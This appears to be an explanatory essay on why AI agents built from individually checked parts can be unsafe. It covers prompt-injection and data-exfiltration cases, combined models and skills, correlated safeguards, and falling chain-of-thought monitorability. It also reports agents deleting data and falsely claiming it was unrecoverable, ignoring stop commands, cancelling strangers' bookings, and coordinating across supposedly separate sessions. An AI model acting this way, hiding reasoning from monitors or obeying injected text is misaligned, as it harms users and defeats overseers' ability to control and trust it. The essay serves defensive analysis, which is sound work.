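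*Machine Failing* uses the Patriot to argue that neither of the older theories is sufficient. It argues that this was not a normal accident, since specialists understood the cause and had a fix. It also argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented the accident, because the real trouble was the distance between the contractors who wrote the software and the soldiers who used it. The claim about culture seems too strong, since a message telling crews to restart every eight hours would very probably have saved the battery's aim, and good organisations send clear messages. But the point about distance is fair, because the danger came from the combination of the clock error, which the developers knew about, and the running time, which the crews knew about.

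### Do AI agents meet Perrow's conditions?

Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in a 2018 paper on regulating for "normal AI accidents". He argued that AI has many of the features that worried Perrow, and that regulators should prepare for accidents as well as try to prevent them. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy considered the two conditions separately and judged AI models to be highly complex already. Older translation programs, for instance, worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the result of each, whereas a modern neural network does the whole job at once, with no intermediate results to inspect.

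They thought AI was still fairly safe in terms of coupling, because few systems connected one model to another, but they expected this to change. They also added two conditions. AI is widely available, so accidents can start in many places, and it is incomplete, meaning that models work well on some inputs and badly on others.

Unlike in 2023, coding agents now often work for hours at a time, and companies run many of them together. Perrow's lists of traits give a rough way to update the judgement.

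| Perrow's trait | In today's agent systems |
|---|---|
| Limited understanding (complexity) | Present: developers can explain only part of what a model does |
| Feedback loops (complexity) | Present: the result of each step shapes the next |
| Common-mode connections (complexity) | Present wherever several agents, or an agent and its monitor, use the same model |
| No time for delay (tight coupling) | Depends on the harness: some agents wait for approval and others do not |
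| Little slack (tight coupling) | Depends on the task: people can undo a draft, but not a leaked password |
| Only one method and one order (tight coupling) | Mostly absent: an agent can change its plan |

Agent systems clearly meet the condition of complexity, but whether they are tightly coupled depends on how people use them. An agent that proposes a change to a program and waits for an engineer to accept it is loosely coupled. The same agent with working passwords, an open network and no one watching is tightly coupled, because it can take hundreds of steps before anybody reads the first one. An AI company can often add a pause, whereas a nuclear plant's designers have little choice about how fast heat builds up in a core. Bianchi and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard, a screen that asks the user to confirm before a language model operates a car's controls.

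The last row of the table doesn't fit Perrow's scheme very well. He counted alternative methods as slack because they help people recover from a fault, but they can also help an agent get around a safeguard. If a network rule blocks one route, an agent that is good at solving problems may find another, and its flexibility then spreads the fault.

### Where the advice differs

All these researchers would distrust a safety case that consisted only of passing results for separate parts, and all think that blaming the operator usually ends an investigation too early. Their advice differs much more, as it would for the company in the invented example, whose coding agent was acceptable with either a long work budget or an open network but not with both.

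Perrow would tell the company to give up the combination, or at least put a pause between the agent and the network. The high-reliability researchers would ask whether the people on duty report odd behaviour and have rehearsed for an emergency, and whether a junior engineer can stop a run without asking permission. Leveson would ask what the agent must never do, which person or program is supposed to prevent it, and whether that controller gets accurate information in time. Kroll and colleagues would ask who had already raised the problem, and whether that person had the power to delay the launch.

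The company could do all of this, but some of the advice conflicts. An extra monitor improves control but adds a part that can interact with the others. Looser connections stop faults from spreading, but Perrow noticed that they also stop warnings. The nuclear plants were loosely connected, which is partly why the news from Davis-Besse didn't reach Three Mile Island.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry mostly tried to improve organisation and control rather than abandon its reactors or switch to a simpler design. Plants got new instruments and better operator training, the NRC stationed at least two inspectors near each plant, and the industry set up its own body to police standards. Perrow had predicted another sixteen or so serious accidents or near accidents within five years. How many there were depends on what counts as "near", but Three Mile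 Island remains the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. Because the industry and the NRC made so many changes at once, nobody can tell from this record which ones mattered.

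## How can AI components that pass their checks form an unsafe system?

Long before anyone built an AI agent, software engineers knew that parts that work on their own can cause problems when combined. A telephone company might sell one feature that plays a tone when a second call comes in and another that forwards calls when the line is busy. Each works on its own, but a customer who buys both has a phone with conflicting instructions for the same call. Engineers call this "feature interaction", and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) treats it as a forerunner of similar failures in agents.

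Conflicting telephone features are mostly an annoyance. A bad combination of parts in an AI agent can do much more harm, because those parts may include private files, passwords and a model that acts on whatever text it reads.

### Three harmless permissions

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

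The danger arises because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably identify where an instruction came from. An attacker can therefore hide a command in an email or a web page, a technique Willison named "prompt injection". For example, if an assistant can read its owner's inbox and send messages, an attacker can email it an instruction to forward any password-reset messages to him. The assistant may well follow that instruction when it reads the email in its ordinary work.

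The theft requires all three permissions. An agent with no access to private data has nothing to leak, an agent that reads only trusted text never receives the command, and an agent that can't send data out can't deliver it. In this idealised picture, seven of the eight possible combinations of permissions are harmless, so even a company that tested every pair would find nothing wrong.

By June 2025 Willison had seen this kind of attack affect more than a dozen products, including some from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But users also connect tools from different makers, and then no single vendor can tell that the combination is complete.

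Data can leak out of a system by a route that is hard to recognise, such as a permission that seems safe. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without asking for approval. The emails could contain images stored on outside websites, and when the user opened such an email, the request for the image could send the website a link to the user's files.

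Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in any session. It may process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, or change things and communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, since it covers actions such as making a payment as well as sending data out. Meta gives three hypothetical examples:

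| Agent | What it can do freely | What its designers restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Search the web and use the customer's personal details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only links from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | Read any page and fill in forms anywhere | It works in an isolated browser without the user's logins |
| Internal coding agent | Use and change the company's live systems | It reads only material from approved authors |

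A developer can apply this rule by reading a list of permissions, without running the model, so it takes much less work than testing. But it covers only one kind of hazard. Meta warns that a user may confirm a request without reading it, and that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The coding agent in the table satisfies the rule but could still delete a live database with no attacker involved.

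### Safe skills and safe models

Many agents now accept "skills", packages of instructions and code that anyone can publish. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often two skills that are acceptable separately become unacceptable together. They recorded which of eight capabilities each skill had, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and listed ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. Of 1,520 skills from a public registry called ClawHub, 651 matched none of the ten. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and in 22% of them the two skills' combined capabilities matched a forbidden combination.

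Wang and colleagues stress that the 22% is an upper bound, because their scanner looks for suspicious words and code and raises many false alarms. They had two AI models label a sample of 200 matches, and a person checked and corrected the labels. After weighting for how common each combination was, about 18% of matches were confirmed, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 27%. With a further assumption about how the matches overlap, this comes to about 4% of all pairs, or roughly 8,600, all of which would be missed by a scanner that examines one skill at a time.

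Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would act on some of these combinations, in which the agent downloads a program and runs it. Asked directly, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 issued commands to do this in all 39 trials and went through both steps in 36. Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate control, they changed only the installed skills. Compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials.

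That control weakens the case against the skills. The agent could presumably do the same thing with its ordinary tools, and the results depended mostly on the choice of model. Compared with the asbestos studies, Wang and colleagues did the equivalent of counting many people with both exposures without showing that having both raised the rate of harm. Their count is still useful for an agent that can reach the network only through a skill.

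Combining models can also be dangerous. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that complies but lacks the skill to do much damage. Either a person or the weak model divided a harmful task, giving the strong model the difficult parts that looked innocent and the weak model the easy parts that were openly harmful. The pairs produced outputs such as insecure code and manipulative posts far more often than either model did alone.

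The argument does not depend on the 2024 models, which are long out of date. The strong model answered only questions that its developer would want it to answer, so it would pass a test of its refusals. The developer can't test it in combination with every weak model, and training it to refuse innocent-looking questions would make it refuse honest users too. How much this matters depends on what else the attacker could have used. If a textbook would have answered the difficult questions just as well, the strong model added little to the danger.

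### A good record somewhere else

Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the software's successful record on a military tanker, the KC-46, was enough to show it was safe. But the tanker's version compared readings from two sensors, while the 737 MAX's version acted on one, and Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators then grounded the whole fleet for well over a year.

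The tanker's record was evidence about how the software worked in the tanker. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes that AI developers limit their evidence in the same way, by stating an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf's version for AI also specifies the application, the people involved and the ways data gets in and out, and she recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

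She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. By that standard, calling a general-purpose model "safe" without naming a use means very little. The 737 MAX also shows that this principle isn't enough, since aviation had it and Boeing's argument from the tanker still succeeded.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). In one of their examples, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the harm depends on who receives the email and what the sender attaches to it.

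This slogan goes a little too far, though. Haiku and Sonnet behaved quite differently when given the same dangerous request, so the model clearly affects safety, even though judging safety also requires other facts.

A change of setting can also expose a weakness in ordinary software. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount a case reported by ABC News, in which an Australian man asked his agent whether it could move him up a waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The normal booking page showed people no way to cancel someone else's place, but the agent worked with the underlying system directly. The agent tested the weakness by removing the person at the front of the waiting list, and couldn't restore the reservation when its user objected.

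Sometimes the people running the checks have already decided that a part doesn't matter to safety. Carmakers rate electronic faults by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could cope, and the lowest-rated parts get only ordinary quality control. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Unwanted activation of the feature got the lowest rating because the driver remains responsible for the car. But if the perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable, the feature prompts drivers to let go just when they need to steer, even though nothing has broken in the usual sense. The example is a worked analysis by engineers at Qualcomm, which makes car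 electronics, and they assumed that the remaining risk was too high instead of measuring it.

### Approving one step at a time

The investor Jason Lemkin spent several days building a product with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. He wrote his most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of business executives, made up four thousand user records, and falsely told him the deleted data could not be recovered. Huang (2026), citing Fortune's account in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that oversight was applied at the wrong level, because Lemkin authorised a task and the software controlled individual operations, but the harm lay in the outcome. Huang writes that a log could contain forty-seven approvals even if no one had approved the result.

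The Replit case is a weaker example of this than it first appears, because deleting 1,206 live records is dangerous in itself and a simple permission rule could have blocked it. Huang's general point holds better when every step is harmless. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it, and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent has permission to read the document, write summaries and send messages, so each check passes even though confidential information leaks. Jiang and colleagues call this "permission laundering".

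A reviewer can catch such a sequence only by remembering where the data came from. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically. In one example, an agent is allowed to query a database and to update a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The system blocks the update if it comes after the query, because database records would then flow to an outside service.

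Asking a person to approve each step may not catch even the obvious cases. In a study of 1,053 paid testers of its coding tool, Anthropic replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, according to figures that Willison quotes. Anthropic had an interest in human reviewers doing badly, because it used the result to promote an automatic mode that it said would have blocked 89% of the harmful actions. But if over 86% of testers failed to refuse a single dangerous command, tired users probably won't notice when forty individually harmless commands cause harm together.

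Stating the desired outcome in advance should help, but only if every part of the agent preserves the instruction. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting her messages in bulk. It continued despite the stop commands she sent from her phone, and she had to shut it down by hand.

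### Many agents at once

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using programs to price the same out-of-print textbook about flies. One program set its price just below the competitor's, and the other set its price about 27% above. Each rule makes some sense when the competitor's price is fixed, and a test of either program under that condition would have found nothing wrong. But together the programs raised both prices by roughly a quarter every round, and the book reached more than $23 million.

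These were very simple programs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes three kinds of failure that could occur among far more capable ones. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when people need them to act independently (collusion).

Collusion complicates testing because testers often treat a thousand runs of an agent as a thousand separate trials. Lu and Bengio recount that the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 incident had been leaving notes for one another in a shared software service, although their test sessions were meant to be separate. If agents can tell one another about a way out, the risk for the group is very different from the risk measured with one agent at a time. Suppose each of a thousand agents has an independent 0.1% chance of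 finding the way out. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with a shared message board that agent can tell all the others.

### What the theorems prove

Two formal results from 2026 address whether combining safe parts produces a safe system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents a system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules for gaining new ones. If an agent starts with the capabilities in set A, its closure, written cl(A), contains those capabilities and all others it can gain by repeatedly applying the rules. The agent is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

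Now take three capabilities, u, v and f, where f is forbidden and the only rule is that an agent with both u and v gains f. Then:

cl({u}) = {u}

cl({v}) = {v}

cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}

An agent with only capability u is safe, and so is an agent with only capability v, but the two agents together are unsafe. This kind of failure requires a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one, any capability the pair could reach would also be reachable by one of them alone, and checking the agents separately would be enough.

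The full proof adds little to that. Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. The more practical part of his work concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe combinations that become safe if any member is removed. A combination is unsafe exactly when it contains one of these sets. Willison's three permissions are one such set, and Meta's rule in effect checks for that one set. Finding all the sets in a large system can be extremely slow, but engineers who have the list can check each new combination quickly.

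The theorem assumes that somebody has written down all the rules correctly, which is hard to do for an agent that finds routes nobody expected. It also assumes that agents never lose capabilities and that adding a capability can only increase the danger, so an analyst would have to code safeguards in reverse, as with the epidemiologists' measures.

Spera also examined 900 multi-tool tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6% contained a step with several prerequisites. Rules with more than one condition are therefore common in agents' work, but this figure does not measure how often they lead to anything forbidden.

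Franco and Gershenson (2026) go further in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, arguing that no test can correctly determine, for every agent, whether it is unsafe. They start from Alan Turing's proof that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it will finish or run forever. They then imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. This agent does harm only if the first program finishes, so a perfect test for unsafe agents would also determine which programs finish, which Turing proved impossible.

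This proof assumes unlimited memory and time, which real computers lack. Franco and Gershenson show that a perfect test does exist under fixed limits, but the problem is then "PSPACE-complete", meaning computer scientists know of no method that stays practical for every case as the system grows. Franco and Gershenson also state that agents proved safe separately can behave unsafely as a group.

The paper's title overstates its theorem. The theorem rules out a test that gives the right answer about every possible agent, but it allows a cautious test that approves only the agents it can verify and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. A company could make this drawback acceptable by giving its agents a few simple tools instead of a general-purpose computer.

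### When separate checks are enough

One good reason to check components separately is that nobody can test every combination. The 651 skills that passed Wang and colleagues' checks form almost 46 million groups of three. Engineers face the same problem with computer chips and aircraft, and they verify many parts separately. They can justify this with assume-guarantee reasoning, a method that goes back to work by the computer scientist Cliff Jones in the early 1980s.

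Each part has a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees. Suppose part 1 meets its guarantee G1 whenever assumption A1 holds, and part 2 meets G2 whenever A2 holds. If the setting ensures A1, and G1 ensures A2, then both guarantees hold in the combined system, and nobody has to test the two parts together. When the parts depend on each other, the proof has to go step by step through time, showing that each part will meet its guarantee at the next step if the other has met its own so far.

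The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because its software assumed that touchdown signals were real, and no other part guaranteed that they were. An engineer could have found this gap without running the software, by writing out what the software assumed and what the other parts guaranteed.

The same reasoning can protect an agent's data. Suppose a database guarantees that it labels every confidential record, and a network gateway guarantees that it blocks anything with that label. Confidential data can still get out if the model between them summarizes a record and leaves off the label. Jiang and colleagues built a system that prevents this with a program between the agent and its tools. Every piece of data has a list of permitted destinations, and no series of steps can add to it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations on both lists. If a contract may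 go to the user or the company archive, and a press release may go to the user or the public website, a summary of both may go only to the user.

Jiang and colleagues limit their claim to data movements that their program can detect, and they assume that each tool has an accurate description. Within those limits, the guarantee holds whatever the model does, which is a great advantage because the model has the least reliable contract of any component.

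### Why models rarely offer guarantees

The basic reason, according to Khlaaf, is that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers can often verify conventional software because they decided how it should behave and wrote instructions to produce that behaviour. The developer of a machine-learning model can measure how often it refuses to help with theft, but can't point to a part of the design that makes it refuse.

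The contract's assumptions are just as difficult to specify. A bridge designer can assume a maximum load, but the developer of a language model would have to describe all the text on which the model behaves well, and nobody knows how to do that for a model that accepts any text. A test result covers only the inputs tested, and an attacker can look for others.

A perfect test score doesn't rule out failure. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, and Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models. If the attempts were independent, an agent that failed 0.4% of the time would still stop all of them about once in eighteen such tests. They probably weren't independent, since many shared a scenario, and real attackers will repeat whatever works. Willison wanted more independent confirmation,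 and he suspected that no automatic check could stop an attack hidden in an innocent-looking software package.

Permissions and network rules can offer firmer guarantees because people write them as exact instructions. A rule that lets an agent read a folder but not change it holds no matter how persuasive an email is. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that uses fixed rules to restrict outgoing network requests. Malicious instructions can still reach the model, but the setting limits what the model can send out after reading them. It also makes ChatGPT less convenient to use, and OpenAI's head of security said it was for people at higher risk, not for everyone.

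A conventional component can work as designed and still guarantee the wrong thing. Anthropic's Claude Cowork let its agent send data only to approved internet addresses, one of which belonged to Anthropic. In January 2026, researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could have the agent upload a user's files to that address, but into the attacker's own Anthropic account. The rule worked as written, but it controlled only which company received the data, and users needed a rule about whose account received it.

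Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat had a subtler gap. To stop the model from putting private facts into a web address, Anthropic let it open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that appeared as links on pages it had already opened. A researcher named Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded the model to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic's rule permitted each link, but the order in which the model followed them revealed the name. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the model from following links on pages it had opened. The system built by Jiang and colleagues might not have stopped this leak either, since the model revealed the name through its choice of links rather than in any data it sent.

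## Do several safeguards multiply protection, or do they fail together?

Every safeguard has gaps, so AI companies use several at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this "defence in depth", a phrase OpenAI used in August 2026 for the controls around its research systems.

Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each misses 5% of harmful events. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one layer makes a miss by another no more likely, the chance that all three miss the same event is the product of the separate chances:

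0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

That is 0.0125%, or one event in 8,000, so three mediocre safeguards would together provide excellent protection. But this calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which nobody can check by testing them one at a time. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme example with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same results in both cases.

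### The beta factor

Aviation relies heavily on the product rule. American regulators expect a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. That is more than 100,000 years, so no laboratory can test for such a low failure rate directly. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that engineers instead test one part, install a backup, and multiply the two failure rates.

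Safeguards can fail together when the same cause affects all of them. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash, which clogged every engine. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted lower down, and the crew landed safely. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance computer and its identical backup shut down milliseconds apart, because each had produced a number too large for it to handle.

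Reliability engineers often allow for such events with the beta-factor model, which splits each layer's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from a shared cause that defeats every layer at once, and the rest are independent. If each of n layers misses a fraction q of harmful events, the joint miss rate is approximately:

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With three layers, q = 5% and β = 10%, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. The independent part is 0.045³, or about 0.009%. The total is about 0.51%, roughly 40 times the rate the product rule gives.

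| Number of layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

The joint rate cannot fall below the shared 0.5%, however many layers the company adds. If the company instead halved β to 5%, the rate for three layers would drop to about 0.26%. A β of 10% is also realistic for hardware. Jones (2025) writes in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation, that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures and that a third or fourth identical unit usually adds little.

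The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats either all the layers or none. Layers can also fail together simply because some harmful events are harder to catch than others. Suppose one in ten harmful events is unusually subtle, and each layer misses 41% of the subtle events and 1% of the rest. Each layer still misses 5% on average. But even if the three layers are independent on any given event, all three miss about 7% of the subtle events, or 0.69% of all harmful events. This matters for AI because a well-disguised request is likely to be difficult for every safeguard that reads it.

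### What AI safeguards have in common

Nobody has published a beta factor for AI safeguards, but they could fail together for several reasons. An agent and its monitor may have learned from much the same text, so both may be weak on kinds of harm that people rarely write about. They may also be versions of the same model. If one policy team defines what counts as harmful, anything it forgets will be missing from both the model's training and the filter's. Monitors that read the same activity log will all miss an action that isn't logged. The safeguards may also all depend on the same assumption about the model, for instance that it writes down its plans before acting.

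*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes on exam questions. It used answers from two public leaderboards, the first covering 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the second 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and about 13% of the time, respectively.

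Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared a basic architecture. Agreement also rose with accuracy, even between models with different makers and designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks. Some wrong answers are usually more tempting than others, so people working separately would also choose the same one more often than chance. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case good models will agree on correct answers that are marked wrong.

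Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which shows how correlation makes the product rule fail. Each firm ranked applicants for the same job with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview from any of twenty firms. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Presumably many of them were a poor fit for the job, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap, but multiplying the rejection rates would have underestimated the share without interviews by a factor of about sixty.

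The other experiment is closer to oversight. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether a model acting as a judge is too generous to models that resemble it. They needed a measure of resemblance that accuracy alone would not inflate, and started from an existing one:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

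Here two models "agree" on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each answer.

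Nine judge models then marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. The more a model resembled the judge, the higher its mark, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models might deserve higher marks and also resemble the judges more, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

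Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. If that has continued, a company that upgrades both its agent and its monitor could improve each one's test scores while making their failures more correlated. However, the models in both experiments are now old, and a model that marks a chemistry answer wrongly may still detect an agent stealing a password. The experiments are good evidence that two different models won't necessarily fail independently, but a company can't use them to choose a value for β.

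### Training methods that share weaknesses

Safeguards such as monitors watch a finished model. Developers also use alignment training to try to make the model behave well, and they can combine several methods. Dung and Mai compared seven such methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. The table covers five of the methods, and "yes" means that the condition could make the method fail. Training from human feedback steers a model towards answers that people rate highly, and training from AI feedback uses another model's ratings instead. Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to teach a more capable model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and change patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

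| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers refuse to pay extra for safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
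| Training on a narrow bad task spoils behaviour generally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three cheapest methods, in the first three columns, have nearly identical weaknesses, so a developer who used all three would have much less protection than three independent methods would provide. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since they share only the last condition, but Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate. They also considered "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It avoids most of the conditions in the table, but would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time, so companies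 in a race would have a strong reason not to build it.

The table's entries are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. A "yes" means only that failure is a real possibility. Two methods with the same weakness might still fail at different times, and the conditions for failure may be unlikely. But the analysis takes little effort and gives a developer some idea of where to look for a shared cause before there is any failure data. By the same reasoning, a new method that fails more often than the existing ones may still be worth researching if it fails for different reasons.

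### When something is looking for the gap

The product rule and the beta-factor model both treat failures as random, like an aircraft flying into volcanic ash. But a human attacker looks for weak points, and a capable agent may do so too if a safeguard blocks its task. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) makes this distinction about nuclear sites, where security has to withstand intelligent people who may think of a plan that its designers did not.

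A miss rate of 5% is an average over the events the testers tried. An agent that searches for ways to finish a task will not produce the same mix. It drops approaches that get blocked and keeps those that work, so the safeguards miss a growing share of its attempts.

An attacker can keep trying even without learning anything from failed attempts. If three layers are independent and have a joint miss rate of 0.0125%, a thousand attempts have about a 12% chance of at least one success. If the shared cause raises the joint miss rate to about 0.5%, that chance is over 99%.

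Layered safeguards protect less when an attacker can learn from failed attempts. A combination lock with three wheels of twenty positions has 8,000 combinations, so a random guess is as likely to succeed as an attack on three independent layers that each miss 5% of attacks. But if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief can set the wheels one at a time and needs at most 60 tries. Similarly, safety layers multiply protection only while an attacker can't tell which layers an attempt got past, which is a good reason for companies not to reveal which layer blocked a request.

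### A safeguard that weakens as models improve

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text for signs of bad intentions, but how well the monitoring works depends on the model as well as the monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model it released in September 2026, reports a substantial fall in monitorability, its term for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour.

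OpenAI had Astra perform tasks and used an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a monitor to answer questions about what Astra had done. The monitor saw only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and outputs, or everything.

| What the monitor could see | Monitorability of Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning; the gap narrows when Astra reasons at length |
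| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

The fall happened mainly because Astra wrote less. It more often left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty, and it can now do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI also measured how well models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of roughly a thousand tokens (words or parts of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model with that much control over its reasoning could, in principle, keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

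There are several reasons not to overstate this. The most worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In one such test, a monitor that had access to everything and was designed to catch as much as possible caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

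However, these reassurances are not entirely independent of the problem. Flags can fall because a model misbehaves less or because monitors catch less of what it does. OpenAI's other tests of Astra's alignment mostly give similar results, but greater capability may weaken these tests too. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest setting. Apollo therefore did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as strong evidence about the model either way. If a more capable model is both harder to monitor and better at recognising a test, its capability is a common cause that can weaken both safeguards, even if they share no data or equipment.

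OpenAI expects that if future models show similar declines, it would soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring. It is working on alternatives, such as reading a model's internal activity. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do what companies now use it for.

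The problem could also spread between companies. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its computation before writing anything down. OpenAI doubts that the design explains Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts mainly worried that competitors would copy the technique and take it further. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

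### Can more safeguards make things worse?

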